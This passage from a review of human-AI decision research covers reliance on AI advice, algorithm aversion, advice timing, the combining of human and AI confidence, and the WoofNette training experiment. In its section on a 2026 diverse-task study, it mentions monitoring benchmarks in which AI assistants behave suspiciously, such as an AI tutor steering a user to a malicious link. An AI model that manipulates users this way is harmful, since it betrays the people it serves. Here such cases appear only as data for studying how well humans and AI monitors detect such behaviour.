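People use agreement between AIs in much the same way. In 54.8% of the decisions where teams revised their answers with AI help, they cited the AIs' agreement as the reason, and those decisions were all correct. Teams switched 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same correct answer, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right. Agreement could also mislead teams, and the rate of overreliance rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

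In the tournament, agreement between the AIs was a good sign that they were right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested what people do when agreement is not a sign of accuracy. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that had looked at both the photographs and the technical details. Half of them also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the details alone. The researchers selected the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these two partial judgments agreed.

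Seeing the partial judgments made people more likely to follow both right advice (74.7% of the time instead of 69.8%) and wrong advice (64.2% instead of 58.1%). The increase came from the cars on which the partial judgments agreed, and disagreement didn't change people's decisions. The result shows that people give weight to agreement without first finding out whether it predicts accuracy. Here it didn't, but participants had no feedback from which to learn that, and in many other settings it would have.

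### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Two older lines of research seem to contradict each other about whether people like advice from machines. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether an algorithm's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. One task was to predict how well business students would do. Participants who had seen the algorithm's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

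Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and then received advice. They shifted their estimates further toward the advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

Several differences between the experiments help explain this. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen the algorithm err, while Logg and colleagues' participants had no record of its performance. Appreciation weakened when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, instead of between the algorithm's and another person's. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

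Self-confidence can explain the last two conditions, since people more readily prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's than to their own. In Wolczynski and colleagues' 2026 finance experiment, the acceptance rate among self-rated experts seemed to fall over a few decisions, although the AI made no mistakes and participants received no feedback. This suggests that people can lose interest in an AI's advice without seeing it make errors.

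Neither aversion nor appreciation describes discrimination, since both only compare how people treat machines and humans as sources.

### Feedback that leaves beliefs unchanged

Algorithm aversion requires people to change their view of an AI when they see it fail, but they often report no change. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each task. On every trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. Participants did not change their rating in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials.

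To judge how much people ought to have moved, Biswas and colleagues used a standard formula for learning from successes and failures. If a person begins with a belief *p* that carries the weight of *S* earlier observations, then after *c* successes and *f* failures the belief should be

(*S* × *p* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *c* + *f*).

For someone who starts at 80% with a weight of ten, one success should raise the belief to 81.8%, while one failure should have a larger effect, lowering it to 72.7%. Some of the unchanged ratings after a success are unsurprising, because few people would bother to move a slider by two points.

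Across all trials, ratings moved about half as far as the formula implied (a slope of 0.49). When ratings moved at all, they moved almost the full amount (a slope of 0.95). People are thus usually described as cautious learners because the average combines many ratings that didn't change with fewer that changed about as much as they should. This comparison is only descriptive, since selecting the ratings that moved also selects the larger responses.

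Participants were more likely to change their rating of the AI when a result was further from what they expected. They were also somewhat more likely to change it after an AI failure than after an equally surprising success, which fits older findings on algorithm aversion. Participants who never changed their rating had seen results just as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their ratings were an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's actual accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for people who had changed their rating at least once.

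People's ratings of an AI can stay the same even when their beliefs about it change, because they round their answers and get tired of sliders. Biswas and colleagues identify a separate calibration failure, in which a person correctly lowers their opinion of an AI but keeps using it as before. They didn't model ratings and use together, so their results don't show how often this happens. Participants changed their ratings about equally often on trials where they had used the AI (30%) and on trials where they had not (33%).

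### A case where people overrode the AI well

People can do much better than most of these results suggest. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had 132 people sort distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each person classified 192 images with an AI's help and 64 without. The AI came in three versions, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate, and 44 participants used each. Participants saw the AI's answer from the start, with darker shades of green marking the categories it rated more likely.

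Participants were more accurate with any of the three AIs than without one, even when the AI was less accurate than they were. They also came close to the ceiling, which is the score they would get if they chose the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review study fell far short of their ceiling.

Because the advice was on screen from the start, the researchers had to infer from overall accuracy whether participants overrode it well. The evidence that they did is strongest for the weak AI, which participants clearly outperformed. With the other two AIs, participants' accuracy was closer to the AI's own, so they could have scored similarly by following its advice most of the time.

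Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three explanations. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they know when they can and can't identify one. Participants had to rate their confidence after each answer, which may have made them think harder. They also learned the right answer after every image, so they could discover where the AI was reliable. All three features were present throughout the experiment, so it cannot separate their effects.

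The explanation from expertise is plausible in one respect, because a person looking at a badly distorted photograph can usually tell that it is unreadable, whereas someone reading a fake hotel review may have no such signal. Knowing when one is likely to be wrong helps, but it doesn't always come with skill. The players in the quiz tournament were also experts, but the teams that were best at answering questions were not the best at using AI. Gor and colleagues found the best balance between overreliance and underreliance among teams of middling ability, and at least one strong team relied on its AIs too little. Similarly, in the finance experiment, people who considered themselves experts rejected more of the AI's good advice.

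Feedback is a better-supported explanation, but it can't be the whole answer either. Over six rounds of the tournament, the rate at which teams chose the right AI when their two AIs disagreed rose from 27.1% to 87.5%. Participants in the experiment that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed also received feedback every time, yet most of their ratings didn't change. But they had only ten trials of each task, while the people classifying images had 192 with the AI. The image task also showed people how uncertain the AI was about each picture, which may have helped them as much as any of the three features that the researchers list.

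### When the advice appears

People may anchor on advice they see first, so several researchers have proposed delaying it. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments, reported in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right on 92.5% of pairs. Participants received no feedback.

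In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's judgment immediately on half of the pairs and had to ask for it on the other half. They asked 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions. When participants had to ask, they did slightly worse on pairs that the AI judged correctly, since they often went without useful advice. They did slightly better on pairs that it judged wrongly, but that difference was too small to be sure of. They followed advice more readily when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. This is probably another effect of self-confidence, since people presumably ask when they are unsure.

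In the second experiment, 77 participants always saw the AI's judgment. A score for how similar the two faces were appeared either automatically or on request. Participants asked for the score on 12.0% of pairs when the AI was right and 19.9% when it was wrong, which suggests they had some sense of which judgments were doubtful. Those who asked were less likely to follow the AI, which lowered their accuracy when the AI was right and did not reliably raise it when the AI was wrong.

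The third experiment most clearly separated participants' own judgment from the AI's advice. In one condition, 86 participants answered alone, saw the AI's judgment only if it contradicted their answer, and could then switch. In another, participants saw the advice from the start. The table gives the outcomes as shares of all decisions.

| | Advice from the start | Advice only after a contrary answer |
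|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake alone and saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
| Right | 92.30% | 93.17% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. The first two experiments partly support this, but in the third both errors became rarer. The fall in overreliance is also partly due to how mistakes are counted. Mistakes that people would have made alone count as accepted advice in the column for immediate advice, but have a separate row in the column for delayed advice. Adding the two rows for delayed advice gives 2.82%, more than the 2.12% for immediate advice.

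Assuming participants would have made the same mistakes alone in both conditions, wrong advice persuaded people more often when it came after their own answer (0.90% of decisions) than when it was there from the start (a net 0.20%). These differences rest on only three AI errors per person in each condition, but they don't support the idea that an independent first answer protects people from wrong advice. The third experiment does show that people can be fairly selective. When the AI contradicted them, they switched about 59% of the time if it was right and about 16% of the time if it was wrong.

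### What tracks the quality of advice

A gap like this one, between 59% and 16%, indicates that people had some evidence about whether the advice was correct. Participants in the face-matching experiment could look again at the two photographs. Quiz players could sometimes check advice against their own knowledge of the subject. When they revised an answer based on that knowledge, they were right 92.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% when they relied on the AIs' stated confidence.

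Explanations help people check AI answers only if they look at the right part of the explanation. Gor and colleagues tested 57 features of the AIs' explanations. A language model's ratings of how well an explanation understood the question and how coherent its reasoning was predicted well whether the answer was correct. The players' choices depended more on surface features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations. Whether the explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both correctness and the players' choices.

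People's confidence in their own answers is an indirect guide to the quality of AI advice. It helps to the extent that people are unsure on the cases they are likely to get wrong and the AI is right more often than they are on those cases. Both conditions held for quiz players on many questions, but only the first held on the film questions, so people who were unsure there relied on an AI that was less accurate than they were. Belief in one's general expertise is even less useful as a guide, because it lowers acceptance equally on every case.

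Similarly, agreement between advisers is informative when they make different mistakes and misleading when they make the same ones, but people seem to follow it in both cases. Labeling advice as machine-generated, or seeing the machine fail once, mainly raises or lowers people's reliance on all the advice.

The experiments on payment and abstention can't show whether either one helps people tell good advice from bad, because the advice in them was nearly always wrong or always right. Paid participants in the film experiments became more accurate by consulting the AI less and overriding it more. If the AI had usually been right, the same caution would have cost them money unless they could tell which of its answers to doubt.

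## How much does human accuracy vary from case to case?

Researchers measure how hard a case is for people by showing it to many of them without advice. If 27 of 30 people recognise a Dalmatian in one photograph and 12 of 30 recognise a malamute in another, human accuracy is 90% on the first and 40% on the second. Each percentage is the chance that someone picked at random from the group would be right, but individuals can differ. A breeder in the group, for example, may recognise malamutes every time.

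### Estimating accuracy on a single case

Answers cost money, so a dataset with thousands of cases may have only six or nine answers for each. If the true accuracy on a case is *p* and *n* people answer it, the standard error of the estimate is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

When human accuracy on a case is estimated from nine people's answers, the standard error is 17 percentage points if half of all people would be right and 10 points if 90% would be. For example, if six of nine people name a breed correctly, the estimate is 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% to 88%.

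Sampling error can look like a real difference between cases. Suppose 1,000 photographs are equally hard, and people are right 70% of the time on each. With nine answers per photograph, about 40 photographs would get a perfect score, and about 99 would get mostly wrong answers. The accuracy estimates would have a standard deviation of 15 points, although the true accuracies didn't vary at all. A researcher who labeled those 99 photographs "hard for people" and retested them would find about 70% accuracy.

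To estimate the real variation, researchers can subtract the part that sampling produces:

variance of true accuracy = variance of the estimates − average sampling variance.

If the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points and sampling alone would produce 15, the true standard deviation is about 20. Averages over groups of cases are much more precise, so a dataset can describe a region well even when its estimates for single cases are imprecise. With nine answers on each of 100 photographs, the standard error of people's average accuracy on those photographs is about 1.5 points.

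### Agreement, accuracy and confidence

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers may use agreement between people as a sign that a case is easy, although people can also agree on a wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, 90% of people give the same answer whether human accuracy is 90% or 10%.

In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) averaged the answers of about 50 people on each of 128 questions with two possible answers. A companion paper, *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022), gives the accuracy of these averages as 90% for questions about paintings, 87% for photographs of cities, and 78% for both sarcasm and income. The average answer was therefore wrong on more than one in five of the questions about sarcasm or income. With about 50 answers per question, sampling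 error can explain only the cases where people were almost evenly split.

Agreement also differs from confidence. Ten people may all lean slightly towards "husky", so that they agree completely but none of them is sure. Or five may be certain that the dog is a husky and the other five that it is a malamute.

### How large the differences are

The questions that Vodrahalli and colleagues used are part of the Human-AI Interaction Dataset. AIMS, a Stanford lab, catalogues it as *HAIID*, with 152 questions and 1,126 people. Participants decided which of two periods a painting came from, which of two US cities a photograph showed, whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, or whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, given details such as age and education. Each task had 32 questions. Participants answered on a sliding scale from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other, so each response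 also recorded their confidence. They then saw advice on the same scale and could move the slider.

The advice was the averaged human answer, shifted slightly at random for each participant. Half of the participants read that it came from an AI, and the other half read that it came from people. Both groups read that it was 80% accurate, and nobody received feedback.

| Task | Average accuracy before advice | Standard deviation between questions | Gain when labelled AI | Gain when labelled human |
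|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 65.7% | 17.0 points | 11.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Cities | 72.1% | 17.1 points | 6.2 points | 3.7 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.9% | 20.3 points | 3.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Income | 70.4% | 28.8 points | 3.5 points | 2.4 points |

About 100 people or more answered each question, so sampling error accounts for less than one point of each standard deviation. The last three tasks have nearly the same average accuracy but very different spreads. The spread for income is about what would result if people were almost always right on half the questions and right only 42% of the time on the other half. This spread may not be typical of such judgments, because the researchers chose questions with a wide range of difficulty. Accuracy can vary as widely in medicine. In a skin-cancer study, it ranged from 6% on the hardest case to 90% on the easiest.

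In the fifth task in the dataset, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions, with advice from a real image classifier that was right 83.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 68% to 74%.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, deliberately varied human accuracy by distorting photographs. They took 1,200 photographs from 16 everyday categories and distorted each at four strengths (80, 95, 110 and 125), producing the 4,800 images in their dataset, ImageNet-16H. The distortion, called phase noise, randomly displaces the patterns of light and dark that make up a picture, so outlines break up as the noise gets stronger. Each of 145 people classified 200 images and rated their confidence in every answer as low, medium or high. The dataset contains 28,997 of these answers, about six per image.

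With six answers per image, the standard error of human accuracy on a single image is up to 20 percentage points, but each noise level has more than 7,000 answers. Human accuracy fell as noise increased, and people were right more often when they reported higher confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also found images on which all six people reported low confidence and at most one was right, while at least four of five image classifiers were right. On other images, all six people were right with high confidence, and at most one classifier was right.

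### When combining two answers helps

Steyvers and colleagues built a statistical model that calculates the most likely category from a person's answer and confidence rating and the AI's probabilities for all 16 categories. It assumes that the person and the AI each have a score for every category. The true category's score tends to be higher than the others, and a larger gap means the person or AI is more accurate. The model also estimates how strongly the person's scores correlate with the AI's, which reflects how much the same images tend to mislead both.

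If *h* is how far the true category stands out for the person, *m* the same for the AI, and ρ the correlation, then for equally noisy scores the combined strength is

√((*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*) ÷ (1 − ρ²)).

The correlation was about 0.33 between a person and an AI, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two different AIs. If each member of a pair is right 80% of the time alone on a 16-way choice, the formula gives an accuracy of about 91% for a person with an AI, 86% for two people and 85% for two AIs. The mixed pair gains most because its members' errors are the most independent.

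The mixed pair can also do best when its members differ somewhat in accuracy. If the person is right 80% of the time, the mixed pair beats both two people and two AIs as long as the AI's accuracy is between about 63% and 96%. Below that range a second person would help more, and above it a second AI would. Beating both of those pairs is a stricter test than complementarity as defined earlier, which requires only that the team beat each of its members. In this model, an ideal combination always passes the easier test unless the weaker party's score adds nothing to the stronger one's (when *m* = ρ*h*, for example).

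The calculation requires a measure of how confident the person and the AI each were about the image in question. At the highest noise level, the pair was right 63.6% of the time when the researchers combined only the two answers. Accuracy rose to 68.6% when they added the person's confidence, to 70.7% when they added the AI's confidence instead, and to 72.2% when they added both. At the lowest noise level, adding both raised accuracy only from 89.5% to 92.7%. A computer weighed the answers in these tests after learning from images with known labels, whereas a person who takes advice has to weigh them unaided.

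*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) describes a simpler method that needs no confidence rating from the person. It multiplies the AI's calibrated probability for each category by how often people give the person's answer when that category is correct. In one example, a person said "dog" and the AI gave "bear" a calibrated probability of 78%. The method took into account how often people mistake bears for dogs and chose "bear", with a probability of 74%. On ImageNet-16H images, the person alone was wrong 9.99% of the time, the AI alone 11.1% and the combination 6.62%.

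Later work extended the approach to AIs that clearly outperform people. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) covers object recognition and a task in which language models predict neuroscience results better than human experts do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, adding a human to the language models still improved the predictions, but only when the method used confidence ratings.

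### A test across diverse tasks

The most recent test of this idea covered a much wider range of work, and the gain almost disappeared. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,886 questions from nine existing sources. Some required searching the web, reading a long story or knowing graduate-level science. In three of the sources, people read a transcript of an AI assistant's behaviour and judged whether it was suspicious. For example, the assistant might steer someone towards a harmful link while tutoring them.

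The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They also collected three to five answers per question from 420 online workers, who could search the web and use AI tools but not rely exclusively on those tools. The workers may therefore have picked up some of the same errors as the AI. The researchers left one source, SimpleQA, out of the combined results because the AI answered 98.3% of its questions correctly. They used 40% of the remaining questions to set their rules and the other 952 to test them.

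| Source | Kind of question | Majority of people right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | Facts found by searching | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY | Long stories | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench | Mixed reasoning | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Suspicious behaviour | 83.3% | 81.7% |
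| SHADE-Arena | Suspicious behaviour | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies | Suspicious behaviour | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All | | 49.9% | 68.9% |

Majority voting raised human accuracy from 43.5% to 49.9% overall, but lowered it slightly on SHADE-Arena, from 43.8%. Voting amplifies people's tendency to be right or wrong on a question. If 60% of people would answer a yes-or-no question correctly, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, but if only 40% would, the majority is right 35% of the time.

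The AI alone answered 68.9% of questions correctly. People were right on another 8.9%, so someone who always knew which to believe could have reached about 78%. Xu and colleagues tried three rules for choosing between the two answers by confidence. The simplest used the AI's answer when its confidence was above a threshold and the human answer otherwise. Another used the human answer only if people were confident and the AI was not. The third used the human answer only when the AI's confidence was both below a threshold and no higher than people's. The best rules scored 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone.

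That gain is four questions out of 952, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. Xu and colleagues estimate that a study of this size had a 5.4% chance of detecting such a small effect, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive. The result does not establish that the combination was better than the AI.

### Why confidence did not find the AI's errors

The rules kept the AI's answer on roughly 93% to 99% of questions. Because the AI was 19 points more accurate than people on average, handing a question to people made sense only when there was good evidence that they would do better on it.

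The AI's confidence gave little indication of which answers were right, because it was similarly distributed over right and wrong answers. A common way to score a confidence signal is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On the questions about suspicious behaviour, every measure of the AI's confidence that the researchers tried scored about 0.5. The AI was right on 76.8% of those questions, and recalibration could only bring its stated confidence closer to that average, without showing which answers were wrong.

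Confidence worked better on a sample of 191 questions from all eight sources, where it scored about 0.8, though part of that probably came from separating easy sources from hard ones. But even a good measure of the AI's confidence identifies only the questions the AI is likely to get wrong, and people may get those wrong too. People and the AI were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, more than twice the share that only people got right.

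Those 191 questions were the ones on which the AI was least confident within each source. On the 122 of them kept for testing, the AI was right 37.7% of the time. Individual people were right 28.4% of the time and majorities 35.2%, so people did no better than the AI even on these questions. Always making the right choice between the AI and the human majority would have scored 53.3%, and the best rule reached 41.8%.

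### Helping people with the low-confidence questions

Xu and colleagues also tested whether help would make people more useful on these questions. In one condition, 46 new participants saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The participants' majority answer was correct on 47 of the 122 questions, one more than the AI.

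Most of the improvement came from accepting the AI's right answers. Individual accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% on questions the AI got right and from 19.3% to 24.6% on questions it got wrong, though the second increase could be due to chance. Participants went along with the AI 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not much.

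Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance. But the 61.0% includes people who would have given the same wrong answer alone, and seeing the suggestions did not lower average accuracy on questions the AI got wrong. The suggestions may still have made some individual answers worse. On 15 of the 191 questions, both suggestions were wrong and most people who saw them answered incorrectly, while most people without help answered correctly. Each group gave only about three answers per question, so some of these reversals are bound to be due to chance.

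In the other condition, the AI split each question into smaller tasks, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to 59 people, and combined the results into a final answer. This helped with questions that require several separate facts. On the 20 questions from FACTS Search, accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for unaided majorities and 30% for the AI. But it failed on all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split this question into ten tasks about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Over all 122 questions, splitting the work lowered accuracy to 29.5%.

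### Which differences a team can use

Human accuracy varies most from one case to the next, but a team can rarely use this variation directly because nobody has measured human accuracy on the photograph or patient that has just arrived. Unless the same case comes up repeatedly, the team has to rely on signs of difficulty, such as the person's confidence or the type of case.

Knowing the kind of case is useful because a team can apply what it learned from earlier cases of that kind to new ones. But large differences in human accuracy between kinds of case help only if the human is more accurate than the AI in some kinds and less accurate in others, as the loan officer was. In the study by Xu and colleagues, human accuracy ranged from 12.5% to 83.3% across question sources, but people outperformed the AI on only one source. A team that knew the source of every question and always used the answer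 from whichever of the two was more accurate on that source would have gained one correct answer out of 952 questions.

Finer regions may be more useful. In Hidden Agenda, people tended to catch social manipulation, such as an attempt to get someone's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Their errors hardly overlapped. In SHADE-Arena, people and the AI disagreed on 60% of the transcripts, more than the 51% expected if their errors were unrelated. The questions were yes-or-no, so one of the two was right in every disagreement, and picking the correct answer each time they disagreed would have given about 80% accuracy. Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the questions afterwards, and have not yet tested whether the patterns could guide the choice between human and AI answers on new questions.

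People also differ from each other, which accuracy per case doesn't show. If half of all people get a photograph right, everyone may be guessing between two breeds, or half may know the breed and the other half may consistently mistake it. Advice would help everyone in the first situation but only half of them in the second. One answer from each person isn't enough to tell which situation it is, although confidence ratings may help. Steyvers and colleagues had too few answers from each person to model individuals, so their model treats all 145 people as equally able. Radiologists, for example, differ in how well they read the same scans. A workplace where the same few people decide similar cases every day could record how accurate each person is on each kind of case, then send cases to whoever is good at that kind or recommend the AI's answer more strongly to those who are not.

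## What did the WoofNette experiment show?

A developer who knows which cases people tend to be unsure about can train an AI to be most accurate on those cases. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, tested this idea with photographs of dogs and everyday objects. They randomly assigned each of 130 people to get advice from one of two AIs. The first was trained in the ordinary way, and the second was trained with more weight on images that people were likely to be unsure about. On its own, the second AI was less accurate than the first (67% against 73%). But people who got its advice were right 75% of the time, compared with 68% for people advised by the first.

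### The threshold rule

The method starts from an assumption about behaviour. Chong and colleagues' chess study and similar work had found that people take advice mainly when they doubt their own answer. Mahmood and colleagues turned this finding into a rule with a sharp cutoff. If C is a person's self-confidence on a case, between 0 and 1, and τ (tau) is that person's threshold, then

final answer = the person's own answer if C > τ, and the AI's answer otherwise.

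For example, someone with a threshold of 0.7 who is 90% sure that a picture shows a church will keep that answer whatever the AI suggests. If the same person is 40% sure that a dog is a Border terrier, they will take the AI's answer, even if the AI is worse at identifying terriers than they are. People with higher thresholds rely on the AI more.

The rule leaves out everything else that might affect the decision, such as how well the AI has done so far. It also applies whether or not self-confidence is justified.

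### From the rule to training weights

If people follow this rule, they ignore the AI's advice when they are confident in their own answers, so its mistakes on those cases do no harm. A developer who knew that everyone's threshold was 0.7 should therefore train the AI only on cases where people's self-confidence is 0.7 or lower, and weight those cases equally.

In practice, thresholds differ between people and change over time. Suppose the developer knows only how they are distributed, and let F(C) be the probability that the threshold is below C. On a case with self-confidence C, the person then keeps their own answer with probability F(C) and takes the AI's with probability 1 − F(C). If each answer has a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, then

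expected team loss = average over all cases of [F(C) × person's loss + (1 − F(C)) × AI's loss].

Training the AI can't change the first part of the sum, which depends only on the person. The developer should therefore minimize the second part by weighting each case by 1 − F(C) in training. Ordinary training weights every case equally.

If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, it has a 90% chance of being below 0.9 and a 40% chance of being below 0.4. In general, F(C) = C, so the weight is 1 − C. A photograph on which people are 90% sure gets a weight of 0.1, and one on which they are 40% sure gets 0.6, so the same mistake counts six times as much on the second.

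On a yes-or-no question, self-confidence ranges from 0.5 to 1, because someone less than 50% sure of one answer would give the other. A threshold spread evenly over that range gives a weight of 2 × (1 − C). This has the same effect as a weight of 1 − C, because only the ratios between weights matter.

The weights help only if the AI must do worse on some cases to do better on others. An AI that could learn to classify every case correctly would have no mistakes to move between regions. The derivation also assumes that people's thresholds stay the same whichever AI they get. This may be wrong, because Lu and Yin found in 2021 that people without feedback judge an AI by whether it agrees with them when they feel sure. An AI trained with these weights makes more of its mistakes on those cases, so people might come to trust it less on hard cases too.

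### Simulated college admissions

Mahmood and colleagues first tried the weights on invented data, where they could control how the decision-makers behaved. They generated 100,000 college applicants, each with a grade average and a test score. The test score was the better guide to the right decision for a privileged group, which made up three quarters of the applicants, while grades were the better guide for the rest. The researchers also reversed some of the right decisions at random to imitate luck in admissions. An AI given only these two numbers cannot be equally accurate for both groups, and ordinary training makes it more accurate for the larger one.

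The simulated decision-makers judged 90% of the privileged applicants and 60% of the others correctly, and their self-confidence was within ten points of these figures. The researchers tried five distributions of the threshold: spread evenly, leaning low, bunched at both ends, bunched in the middle, and fixed at 0.75. They trained five AIs, each with the ideal weights for one distribution, and a sixth in the ordinary way, then tested all six with every distribution.

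Teams gained most when the weights matched the thresholds. Mismatched weights usually helped too, except when the thresholds were clustered at both ends of their range. The researchers used the simple weight 1 − C in their later tests because it did reasonably well in many cases.

Another simulation varied how much the strengths of people and the ordinary AI overlapped. The weights helped most when both were better at judging privileged applicants. When people were better at judging the other group, the ordinary AI already made up for their weakness, so the weights changed little. The AI in the earlier loan officer example also made up for a human weakness, since it was best at judging the new firms that the officer judged badly.

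The last simulation made self-confidence a worse guide to accuracy. Some decision-makers were about 70% sure about privileged applicants but right 90% of the time, and some were about 80% sure about other applicants but right 60% of the time. Teams did better with the confidence-based weight, 1 − C, than with a weight based on people's actual accuracy, especially when self-confidence was badly calibrated.

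This result occurs because people who are wrong but sure of themselves ignore advice. Making the AI more accurate on those cases therefore has no benefit, even though people most need help where they are most often wrong. When people are right but unsure, they replace a good answer with the AI's, so the AI's answer needs to be good too.

The simulated people followed the threshold rule by design, so the simulations test how well the weights work when people behave this way. Only an experiment can establish whether real people follow the rule.

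### The photographs and the pilot study

Mahmood and colleagues built WoofNette, a benchmark of ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Five classes are objects that most people recognise easily: churches, garbage trucks, gas pumps, golf balls and parachutes. The other five are dogs: Australian terriers, Border terriers, dingoes, Old English sheepdogs and Rhodesian ridgebacks. WoofNette has 9,446 training images and 4,054 test images, each only 128 by 128 pixels.

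To set the weights, the researchers needed a self-confidence value for every training image. They began with a pilot study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, where people classified 500 of the training images without an AI. The participants made 4,644 classifications, about nine per image.

The researchers used agreement, the share of people who gave the most common answer for an image, as a stand-in for self-confidence. If eight out of nine people say "golf ball", for example, self-confidence counts as 0.89 and the weight is 0.11. If four say "Australian terrier", three say "Border terrier" and two say "dingo", self-confidence counts as 0.44 and the weight is 0.56. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to predict this share from the image, and used its predictions to weight the training images.

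The paper's figures for the pilot are inconsistent. It reports 4,644 classifications from 206 participants who each classified 18 images, but that would make only 3,708. Reaching 4,644 would require 258 participants. The number of participants may be wrong, because 4,644 classifications do come to about nine for each of the 500 images.

### Is agreement a good substitute for self-confidence?

Some evidence supports the substitution. Koriat and Yehudai (2026), in *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments*, summarise studies of two-choice questions in which people were more confident in an answer when more of the other participants had chosen it, even if it was wrong. So on questions that most people got wrong, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. The threshold rule depends on how sure people are, whether or not they are right, so agreement may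 suit it better than accuracy would.

However, people can be confident in their judgments even when they disagree with each other. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) asked people whether a photograph supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. Five people judged each photograph and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.41 when all five agreed and still 4.76 when they split three to two.

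If the same is true of dog breeds, the researchers' method underestimates how sure people are about the images they disagree on. The weights would then make the AI more accurate on images where many people ignore its advice.

Agreement also can't fall to zero. If nine people guess at random between the five kinds of dog, the most common answer still gets an average of about 39% of the votes. An image on which everyone is guessing therefore gets a weight of about 0.6 on average. This limit has little effect on the method, because dog images still get much more weight than easy objects.

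### Two AIs held at human level

Both AIs were ResNet-50 networks trained further on WoofNette. Training for the standard AI weighted all images equally. Training for the other, which the paper calls the complementary AI, weighted each image by 1 − C, where C was the predicted agreement on that image.

The researchers stopped training each AI at about 65% accuracy, close to what people had scored in the pilot. They explain that full training would have made the AIs extremely accurate, leaving people little chance to improve on them. On the whole test set, the standard AI was right 69% of the time and the complementary AI 65%. On the images that participants saw, the figures were 73% and 67%.

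The researchers deliberately kept the AI at roughly human level by stopping its training early. Anyone who only wanted these photographs classified would finish the training and let the AI do it, so the results are more relevant to tasks where the best available AI is only about as accurate as people. Stopping early probably also made the weights matter more, since a fully trained network could have learned both the objects and the dogs well. Mahmood and colleagues also simulated other stopping points, and teams always did better with the complementary AI, but by varying amounts.

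### Results with 130 people

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. Each completed a tutorial, then classified 18 images with advice from one of the two AIs. The images were a random sample from a set of 300 test images that was half objects and half dogs. Participants earned $1.20, plus five cents for each right answer if they got more than 70% right. The 130 people who passed two attention checks gave 2,340 answers.

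| Images | People alone (pilot) | Standard AI alone | Complementary AI alone | Team with standard AI | Team with complementary AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 46% | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| High-confidence | 72% | 85% | 64% | 81% | 85% |
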